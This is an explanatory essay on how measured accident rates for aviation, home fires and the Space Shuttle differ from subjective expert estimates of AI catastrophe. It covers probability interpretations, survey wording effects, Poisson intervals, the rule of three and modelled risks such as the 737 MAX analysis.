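# Measured accident rates and disputed estimates of AI catastrophe

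## What is being compared: accident records and degrees of belief

People who argue for caution about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with a plane that might crash. The best-known version comes from Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, they asked readers of The New York Times whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it told them it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. The three took the 10% figure from a 2022 survey of AI researchers.

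The comparison has since come into general use. In January 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) likened the risk that expert forecasters see in AI to five Dreamliners, which are large Boeing airliners, crashing every day. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to picture Boeing's head of safety giving such a warning before take-off. Two weeks later, a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), offered a ticket for a flight with the same odds.

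The plane comparison is persuasive because almost nobody would board, and deciding that takes no theory of probability. The engineers know the machine better than the passengers do, so deferring to them seems sensible. Flying is also so safe that a 10% chance of a crash sounds shockingly high, and people know it is safe because somebody has counted the flights and the crashes.

The 10% in the story is the engineers' opinion about one plane, not an accident rate. No airline runs a model that crashes one time in ten. Passengers trust the opinion because engineers' opinions about planes usually rest on a great deal of testing and experience. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) raised this objection the day after the essay appeared, arguing that flight safety rests on physics, mechanics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Some of the people who give the estimates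 partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess.

### Counting cases and holding beliefs

A measured frequency is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. A courier firm that lost 30 of its last 100,000 parcels has a measured loss frequency of 0.03%. To estimate the chance of losing tomorrow's parcel, the firm needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases whose frequency it applies to a new case. The firm could use all parcels, or only parcels sent abroad in December, which probably have a higher loss frequency.

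Some philosophers have held that probability is such a proportion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek explains this frequency interpretation and its problems with rare events. On this view, a coin tossed once and then melted down has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it was, and a coin never tossed has no probability of heads. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the limiting frequency in an endless series of trials, wrote that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. By that standard, a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is not a probability, so it can be neither too high nor too low.

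The degree-of-belief interpretation allows a person to assign a probability to an event that will happen once or never. This probability is called a credence, and it expresses how strongly the person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The introductory essay *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* gives the everyday example of someone who goes to the shop because the butter will probably run out by tonight. The shopper has no record of butter consumption and no statistical model, but it is reasonable to hold this belief and act on it.

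The classic way to measure a credence, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the butter runs out and nothing otherwise. A shopper who thinks £80 is a fair price, whether buying or selling, has a credence of 80%. Bets also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a commuter would pay £20 for a similar ticket that wins if the bus is early and £30 for one that wins if it is late, but would sell a ticket that wins in either case for £40. The commuter pays £50, receives £40, and loses the £10 difference whatever the bus does. If the bus is early or late, the commuter wins £100 but owes it to the holder of the third ticket, and if the bus is on time, no ticket pays.

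Bets are an awkward way to measure belief in a catastrophe, since the winner may not survive to collect. Hájek mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not anyone trades. A deeper problem is that the rules of probability allow someone to be 99.9% sure of an absurdity, as long as their other degrees of belief are consistent with it. A degree of belief therefore needs some further connection with the world before anyone else has reason to care about it.

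Tonight's flight, like an AI catastrophe, is a single case, and it will either crash or land. An airline passenger uses the accident rate for flights as a class to form a credence about this one. The cautious flyer and the person worried about AI therefore both act on a credence, but only the flyer's is based on an accident record.

### Chance, ignorance and Knight's uncertainty

A probability can describe something unsettled in the world, or only what a person doesn't know. Suppose someone tosses a coin, covers it with a cup and asks for the probability of heads. The coin has already landed, so an answer of 50% reflects only what the guesser doesn't know, and anyone who looks under the cup will change it to 0 or 100%. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* treats every coin toss this way, on the grounds that the starting conditions determine how the coin will land. Readers objected in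 the comments that the universe hasn't been shown to be deterministic, and that both kinds of probability can exist. The objection seems fair, because the decay of a radioactive atom is the usual candidate for real chance.

A 10% accident rate and a 10% degree of belief mean different things. If each of an airline's flights had an independent 10% chance of crashing, about ten in every hundred would crash. An engineer who is 10% sure that a plane's design has a fatal flaw believes that either nearly all planes of that design will crash or nearly none will. The engineer could find out which is true through more research, but research can't help the airline's passengers choose a safe flight. Much of the uncertainty about AI looks like the engineer's, because people disagree about whether a method of keeping very capable systems under control will work at all.

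A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives three examples: a coin known to be fair, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unfamiliar device whose results somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The right credence in heads is 50% for all three. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much knowledge went into it can ask. This is right but incomplete, because new evidence can affect the three credences differently. After ten heads in a row, the credence in heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but about 70% for the biased coin if its bias is 70 to 30.

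The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. Where they don't know this, generally because the situation is too close to unique to belong to a group, he used the word "uncertainty". The courier firm faces risk, since at £50 a parcel it can expect to pay about £1,500 for every 100,000 it carries, and it can cover this by adding 1.5p to each price. The owner of the first bookshop in a new town faces uncertainty, because there is no record of a hundred similar shops in similar towns.

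Knight allowed probabilities for unique events, though people sometimes read him as forbidding them. He wrote that a person with a single decision to make puts an opinion in the form of so many successes in so many trials and feels towards it as towards any other probability. In an isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how the person acts. Knight doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, but he allowed one exception, a decision with someone's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction is about as clear an example of that exception as there is. Humanity cannot spread the loss over many cases and add a little to the price, as the courier does, because it can go extinct only once.

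### Calibration

If credences needn't come from counts, people need another way to judge them. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on fifty days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a version of this test in the 1920s. He imagined a person who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, and said the best credence for that person to have in each such judgment is the proportion of yellow toadstools that actually are unwholesome.

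Calibration therefore also depends on frequencies, but these are frequencies of the forecaster's successes and failures across many forecasts, which need not concern the same kind of event. One outcome settles very little, since neither a dry day nor a wet one refutes a 20% forecast of rain. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, saying 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Nobody can build up a record on human extinctions, so a forecaster can only offer a record on other questions.

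### What the AI number is a number of

Everyone knows what counts as a plane crash, but "AI catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. People in the field use p(doom) for the probability that AI causes a disaster of the worst kind. As Axios noted, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Forecasters who want something countable may set the threshold at a million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people) or extinction. Any disaster that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones, so a consistent person cannot give a higher threshold a greater probability. Someone might hold 20% for a million deaths, 5% for a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction, and a newspaper could truthfully report any of the three as that person's estimate. Loss of control can't be placed on this scale because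 it might leave everyone alive.

In practice, people don't always keep to one threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. In 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger to take seriously without panic.

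In the survey behind the plane comparison, answers varied with the wording of the question. AI Impacts sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and a quarter gave it zero. The researchers then asked smaller, randomly chosen groups about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question named future AI advances as the cause, but 10% when it named human inability to control future AI systems, even though the second event is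 narrower and so cannot be more probable.

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called this result weird and suggested that it may just reflect the different people who got each question. The claim that half the engineers see a 10% chance holds for the question about control, which only some of the 700 answered, and very nearly holds for the vaguer question about "extremely bad" outcomes. On the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment, half the researchers gave a chance of 5% or more, which would still be enough to keep people from boarding a plane.

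A probability also needs a time span. The risk of a flight covers the length of that flight, while the survey asked about the long run and Hubinger about ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is equivalent to about 1% a year, or about 55% over 75 years. A 10% risk over 75 years is equivalent to 0.14% a year.

An estimate of catastrophe can also depend heavily on what people do in the meantime. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without more robust ways of aligning it with human purposes. This warning is conditional. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 60% if developers go ahead without such methods and 1% otherwise, and thinks it 20% likely that they will go ahead. The overall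 probability is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 13%. The same person could honestly answer 60% if the question assumes that developers go ahead, and 13% if it doesn't.

Some surveys include the condition in the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used the question about future AI advances with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The added word may explain some of the gap, as may the fact that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

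An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe therefore means little without a stated time span, a threshold for how severe an event must be to count, and an assumption about how people will act. Even then it is a degree of belief, while a plane's accident rate is based on counted accidents. Does comparing the two make AI estimates look firmer than they are, and if the estimates are not firm, what should a prudent person or government do?

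## How exact a measured accident rate is

The accident rate for planes comes from counting flights and crashes. Someone has to decide which events to include, and a year of flying has so few fatal crashes that chance can change the rate a lot.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. That is 0.21 per million flights, or one in every 4.8 million. From 2021 to 2025 the rate was one in 5.6 million, compared with one in 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

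### Deciding what counts

IATA counts accidents only on commercial flights by aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kg, which excludes private jets, military flights and test flights. An event is an accident if it kills someone or does serious structural damage, usually meaning repairs costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower. IATA hasn't raised the $1 million limit since 2005, so inflation gradually brings milder damage into the count.

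The rules also leave out aircraft shot down in conflict zones, which IATA treats as a security matter. IATA (2025) reported two in 2024, with 43 deaths in total. Including them would raise that year's fatal accidents from seven to nine. Leaving them out makes sense for an engineer studying how planes fail, but not for a passenger who wants to know the chance of dying on a flight.

IATA also revises its accident rates for past years. IATA (2024) first reported 30 accidents of all kinds in 2023, or 0.80 per million flights, and called this the lowest rate in over a decade. A year later it gave 42 accidents and a rate of 1.09. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the rate for 2023 is 1.16, and three other years since 2016 have lower rates. IATA had revised its definition of an accident and obtained better data on accidents and flights. It has also raised the rate for 2024 by a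 quarter, from 1.13 to 1.42. The number of fatal accidents stayed at one for 2023 and seven for 2024, probably because a death is harder to dispute than the cost of repairs.

### How much luck is in the count

IATA tries to count every accident, but its accident rate still has statistical uncertainty because a calendar year is an arbitrary sample of time. The New Mexico Department of Health gives this reason for the uncertainty in health statistics that cover a whole population. With the same planes, crews and rules, 2025 could have had five fatal accidents or twelve. A passenger cares about the underlying rate, which is the average over a very long time under those conditions.

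Statisticians usually describe this kind of luck with the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that are rare, independent of each other and equally likely at any time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses it for death counts. If the underlying average is m events a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Even if the average is exactly eight, only 14% of years will have eight events.

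The averages that fit a count of eight fatal accidents range from 3.45 to 15.76 a year. If the average were 3.45, a count of eight or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 15.76, a count of eight or fewer would be equally rare. These limits form a 95% interval, and intervals calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time. The CDC publishes a table for finding the limits by multiplying the count, and the multipliers for eight events are 0.4317 and 1.9704. Dividing both limits by 38.7 million flights gives a range of 0.09 to 0.41 fatal accidents per million, and the top of that range is more than four times the bottom.

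Five years of data give a much more exact rate. Airlines made about 172.5 million flights from 2021 to 2025, with one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about 31 in total. The factors in the CDC's table for 31 events are 0.6795 and 1.4194, which give a range of 21 to 44 accidents, or 0.12 to 0.26 per million flights. The top of the range is now about twice the bottom. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so it is about 35% of a count of eight and 18% of a count of 31. Halving that percentage takes four times as many events, so as accidents become rarer, it takes more years of data to measure the rate with the same precision.

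The rise from seven fatal accidents in 2024 to eight in 2025 is therefore too small to show whether flying became more dangerous. There is better evidence that it became safer over the decade. If airlines flew about as much in 2012–2016 as in 2021–2025, the older rate implies about 49 fatal accidents in the earlier period, compared with 31 in the later one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

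Measured rates can also seem more exact than the evidence allows. In its report on 2023, IATA wrote that a person would have to fly every day for 103,239 years, on average, to experience a fatal accident. There was one fatal accident that year, so the figure is the number of flights, 37.7 million, divided by the days in a year. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from about 18,500 years to about 4 million. Calculating the average wait from IATA's fatality risk for 2025 gives about 16,000 years.

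The uncertainty in the rate depends on the number of accidents rather than deaths, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. In 2025, 394 people died on board in eight separate accidents, 241 of them in one Air India crash. Treating the deaths as 394 independent events would give an interval of only about 10% either way, which is too narrow.

### One flight, many reference classes

To apply these rates to tonight's flight, a passenger has to choose a reference class, as the courier firm did for its parcels. IATA's fatality risk shows how much the choice matters. An accident that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the total, one that kills half of them adds 0.5, and IATA divides the total by the number of flights in millions. The result is the chance of dying on a flight picked at random, and the size of the plane doesn't affect it.

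Fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, though fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight. The 2024 accidents were equivalent to about 2.3 planes lost with everyone on board, and the 2025 accidents to about 6.6. IATA attributes the rise to a small number of accidents and points to the Air India crash and a mid-air collision over Washington, which together caused 77% of the deaths on board. Because the measure counts the share of people killed on each plane, not the number, those two accidents can have added at most 2 to the total of 6.6. Without them, the risk would still have been about twice that of 2024.

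The regional numbers vary far more. In 2025, fatality risk was zero for airlines registered in Europe and 2.19 per million flights for those registered in Africa. The year before, the order was reversed, with 0.03 in Europe and zero in Africa. African airlines make only about 0.9 million flights a year, so their 2025 rate represents the equivalent of about two planes lost with everyone on board. Five-year averages are steadier, and IATA's update gives them for several groupings of the same flights.

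| Flights grouped together, 2021–2025 | Fatality risk per million flights |
|---|---|
| All airlines | 0.12 |
| IATA member airlines | 0.03 |
| All jets | 0.04 |
| All turboprops (propeller planes with turbine engines) | 0.77 |
| European airlines | 0.01 |
| African airlines | 1.83 |
| African airlines' jets | 0.00 |
| African airlines' turboprops | 4.12 |

Someone flying from Nairobi to London on an African airline's jet belongs to at least four of these groups. The risk could be 0.12, 0.04, 1.83 or zero, and all four numbers are correct. This is the reference class problem. Statistics can give the frequency for each class but can't determine which class is the right one for this flight. A narrower class resembles the flight more closely but contains fewer accidents, so its rate is less certain. The narrowest class contains only this flight, so it has no measured rate before the flight takes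 place.

People choose among reference classes using what they know about causes. If the type of aircraft and the quality of maintenance explain most of Africa's high rate, a well-run airline's new jet belongs with other well-run airlines' jets. That seems sensible here, but it depends on a judgement about why planes crash. Sceptics of AI estimates say that AI has no reference class at all, which would be a much worse problem than having to choose among four.

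### From all homes to one home

House fires are common enough that chance has little effect on the measured rate. MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from the ministry responsible for housing and fire services in England, gives 26,180 fires in homes in the year to March 2026. According to *Dwelling stock estimates, England, 31 March 2025*, there were 25.8 million homes, so about one in 985 had a fire that year. The Poisson interval is only about 1% either way. At the same rate, a household would have about a 5% chance of at least one fire in fifty years. The count includes only fires that the fire service attended, so it excludes those that people put out without calling for help.

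However, the risk of death or injury from fire isn't the same for everyone, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* page. In England, fires of all kinds killed 14.7 people per million among those aged 80 and over, compared with 4.3 per million overall and 0.9 among children aged 6 to 10. Smoking materials start 7.6% of accidental home fires but account for 27% of the deaths in them, so a household without smokers can estimate its risk of death from an accidental home fire as about a quarter below the average.

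Further adjustments of this kind can overlap. Fires in bungalows kill 15.7 people per thousand fires, twice as many as fires in houses, but older people often live in bungalows, which probably explains part of the difference. If a man of 85 in a bungalow multiplied his risk once for his age and again for his home, he would be counting his age twice.

Some of the numbers can't be interpreted alone. MHCLG reports that 23% of home fires were in homes without a smoke alarm. Whether that is a lot depends on how many homes have no alarm. If one home in ten had none, those homes would have 2.7 times as many fires per home as the rest, but if one in four had none, they would have slightly fewer. Even the higher rate would not show that lacking an alarm causes fires, because an alarm may help people put a fire out before they need to call anyone.

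The choice of what to divide by can reverse a trend. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports that deaths in home fires in the United States have fallen since 1980, while deaths per thousand reported fires have risen by 25%, from 7.1 to 8.9.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A count of zero gives a measured rate of zero, which shouldn't be taken as the true rate. The usual remedy is the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the derivation to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the probability of the event in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest risk that is reasonably consistent with seeing no events.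 The answer is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. For an airline with 100,000 flights and no fatal accident, the rule excludes only rates above 30 per million, about 170 times the world average. The airline would need nearly 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show from its own record that it was no worse than average. The zero in the table for African airlines' jets comes from perhaps 2.5 million flights, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per million. For a new type of aircraft, n is zero, so the rule can't give an upper limit.

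Most people would doubt that the small airline is 170 times as dangerous as others, because they know how airlines in general perform. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argued for including such knowledge in the calculation. When there are no events, the answer depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions. But the old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might have been 95% sure beforehand that the new one's rate was below 0.75%. Combining those beliefs with the results from the same 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

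An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate, even for someone who wants to be careful. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate was lower and gave a 5.3% chance, so assuming the worst about the test had made the disorder look less likely.

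### Whether the future resembles the record

Every calculation so far assumes a stable process, in which the causes of accidents stay the same as when the record was made. This is never quite true. Fires attended in England fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2013, so a forecast made in 2004 from the record alone would have been badly wrong by 2013. If flying had a steady rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, a year with at most one fatal accident, like 2023, would occur only about once in eighty years. That year may have been luck, since anyone looking over a run of years will notice the most unusual one, but the underlying rate may also have changed.

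New dangers are harder to allow for. Reports of false satellite-navigation signals reaching aircraft almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA. If such a signal causes a crash next year, the five-year average will have included very little of that risk. Rare large disasters are similarly hard to allow for. High-rise flats had the fewest deaths per fire of any type of home in England in the latest year, with two deaths. In the year to March 2018 there were 73 deaths, 72 of them in the Grenfell Tower fire. The measured risk of living in a high-rise flat therefore depends heavily on whether the record includes that year.

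Measured accident rates therefore involve a good deal of judgement, but it has a limited effect on them. Changes of definition changed IATA's accident rate by less than half, and five years of data determine the fatal accident rate to within a factor of about two. The choice of reference class can change the rate far more, but even the worst group in the table, African airlines' turboprops, has a fatality risk about 24,000 times lower than the 10% in the story of the plane.

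New data also correct mistakes fairly quickly. At the recent average rate, a year with as many flights as 2025 should have about seven fatal accidents. If flying became three times as dangerous, there would be about 21, far too many to be chance. The industry would know within a year, but only because about 14 extra fatal accidents had happened. Finding out why would take longer, since investigators have published final reports on only 63% of the accidents from 2019 to 2023.

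## Probabilities for machines and events without a record

A new type of airliner has no accident record when it first carries passengers, so its regulator relies on a modelled probability. This is a probability calculated from a theory or from the parts of a system, for an event with few or no recorded cases. It is less reliable than a count of crashes, but other people can check its reasoning and many of its inputs, which is hard to do with a belief that has no calculation behind it. Some modelled probabilities are now old enough to compare with what happened afterwards, and their accuracy has ranged from good to very poor.

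### Calculating a risk from its parts

Engineers often draw these calculations as diagrams. A fault tree traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree traces one failure forward to its possible consequences.

Suppose a hospital's operating theatre has never lost all its power during an operation, and the hospital wants to know how often that will happen. Both the mains and the backup would have to fail. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start or if the switch that connects it sticks. According to the hospital's records, the mains fails during 1 operation in 1,000, the generator fails to start in 1 test in 50, and the switch sticks in 1 test in 200. The chance that the backup fails is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5%, so the chance of losing all power is 0.001 × 0.025, or 1 in 40,000 operations.

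An event tree then continues the calculation from the power failure to the harm it might cause. If the battery lamps fail one time in ten, and a dark theatre harms the patient one time in four, a power failure will harm a patient in about 1 operation in 1.6 million. The hospital couldn't measure this frequency directly, so it calculated it from several others, most of which it could measure, though the "one time in four" is probably a surgeon's guess.

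The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. If one mains failure in 20 comes from a flood that also disables the generator, the chance of losing all power triples to about 1 in 14,000. The hospital could not have told from the original diagram that the flood was missing.

### One failure per billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known target for this kind of calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that aircraft designers may have to show that a catastrophic failure has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The target applies separately to each kind of failure that could destroy the plane.

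Guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator explains where the billion comes from. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Officials therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from faulty systems per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily according to the guidance, that an airliner has 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, and divided the allowance equally among them, so each kind is allowed once per billion hours.

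Nobody can test a plane against this target before it enters service. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a billion. A fleet of 4,800 planes flying eight hours a day would need more than 200 years to fly that many hours. Designers instead calculate the probability of failure from the reliability of the parts, and they meet the target mainly by duplicating parts. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

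The weak point is again the assumption that failures are independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off from Jakarta. Investigators found that MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the nose down, had put the plane into a dive, apparently because a faulty sensor gave it false readings. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to recover, but its directive didn't mention MCAS.

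On 3 December the FAA completed an analysis of what would happen if Boeing left the software as it was. The FAA's analysts projected as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that 4,800 planes would eventually fly and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive successfully. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported on the analysis a year later, when a congressional committee released it.

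The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later.

The projection of 15 crashes covered decades, so it was a weaker reason to ground the plane at once than it may sound. If each plane makes four two-hour flights a day for 30 years, 15 crashes works out to one in 14 million flights. That rate is about 36 times the design target for a single kind of failure, but it would add only about 40% to the recent world rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. With about 350 planes in service, the chance of another such crash between 3 December and 10 March would have been about 1%.

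Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, said the agency had used the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix the software. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until new software was ready. If the numbers were right, a few more months of flying carried a 1% chance of losing a full airliner, which is a small risk but one that few passengers would knowingly accept.

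The assumption about crews was the weakest input, since there was hardly any record of how pilots responded to this fault after reading the directive. A crash required both a false sensor reading and a crew that failed to recover, so the projected number of crashes should rise in proportion to the share of crews that fail. If half of them failed, the projection would be 750 crashes, and the chance of another crash by 10 March would be nearly 40%. The Ethiopian crash was therefore about 40 times as likely under that assumption as under the FAA's. This doesn't show that half of crews would fail, because sensors may also have failed more often than the analysts expected.

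### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a better test of modelled probabilities, because people inside the programme gave very different estimates and NASA then flew it for another 25 years. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, and engineers at the booster supplier had argued against launching.

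The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

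The engineers' estimate was close to the record of other rockets. A safety officer had found that about 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

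Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that NASA had to study the risk of a launch accident because one shuttle was due to carry plutonium. The study found that boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that this choice had no quantitative justification. Management's number was closer to a statement of how safe the Shuttle needed to be than to the modelled probability it resembled.

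Estimates for the main engines varied almost as much. NASA's management again gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' running time. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, with only three failures in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a flight lasts about 500 seconds, that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. His estimate drew on a count of past failures, but the allowance for one more surprise was a judgement.

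### What the Shuttle's flights showed

The two estimates can be compared by dividing the probability of what happened under one by its probability under the other. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. The chance of this was 0.99999^24, or 99.98%, if management was right, and 0.99^24, or 78.6%, if the engineers were right. The safe flights favoured management's estimate, but only by about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger had a probability of 0.001% on management's estimate and 1% on the engineers', so it favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Together, the 25 flights favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1.

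The table follows someone who began 99% sure that management was right and 1% sure that the engineers were.

| Flights | Credence in management's 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Before the first launch | 99% |
| After 24 safe flights | 99.2% |
| After the loss of Challenger on flight 25 | 11% |
| After 87 more safe flights | 23% |
| After the loss of Columbia on flight 113 | 0.03% |
| After 22 more safe flights, when the programme ended | 0.04% |

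It would have taken a long run of safe flights to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of loss from a 1 in 100,000 chance, because a safe flight is very likely under either estimate. A single loss was enough to change the mind of someone who had been almost certain of the lower estimate.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. With so few losses, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes the engineers' estimate. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. This simplified calculation considers only two possible rates and assumes every flight was equally risky, although NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger.

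It also ignores near misses, such as the several flights before Challenger on which hot gas eroded the O-rings. If erosion was even five times as likely on the engineers' view of the Shuttle as on management's, one flight with erosion was stronger evidence for the engineers' view than all 24 safe landings were for management's. Officials instead saw a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. NASA had modeled the erosion by fitting a curve to data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve predicted.

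Modelled probabilities can also be too pessimistic. Jones reports that an analysis for the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator stopped such work, fearing the numbers would do irreparable harm. Six of Apollo's seven attempts to land on the Moon then succeeded, and every crew that left for the Moon came home. The analysis may still have been reasonable for the design it examined, since awareness of the danger led engineers to make the missions safer. After Challenger, NASA resumed calculating risk and put the Shuttle's at roughly 1 in 100.

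The philosopher Huw Price compares the warnings before Challenger with warnings about AI. One objection is that the Shuttle's engineers had probabilities based on evidence, while AI researchers don't. Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that this is a difference of degree, because there were no large statistical trials to draw on for Challenger either. The Shuttle itself had no such trials, but the difference is still large. The engineers had measurements of damaged seals from earlier flights and a record of nearly 2,900 rocket launches, and nobody has a similar record for AI systems more capable than people.

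### Igniting the atmosphere

A physical theory can sometimes take the place of a record. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working towards an atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and set the atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it couldn't. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

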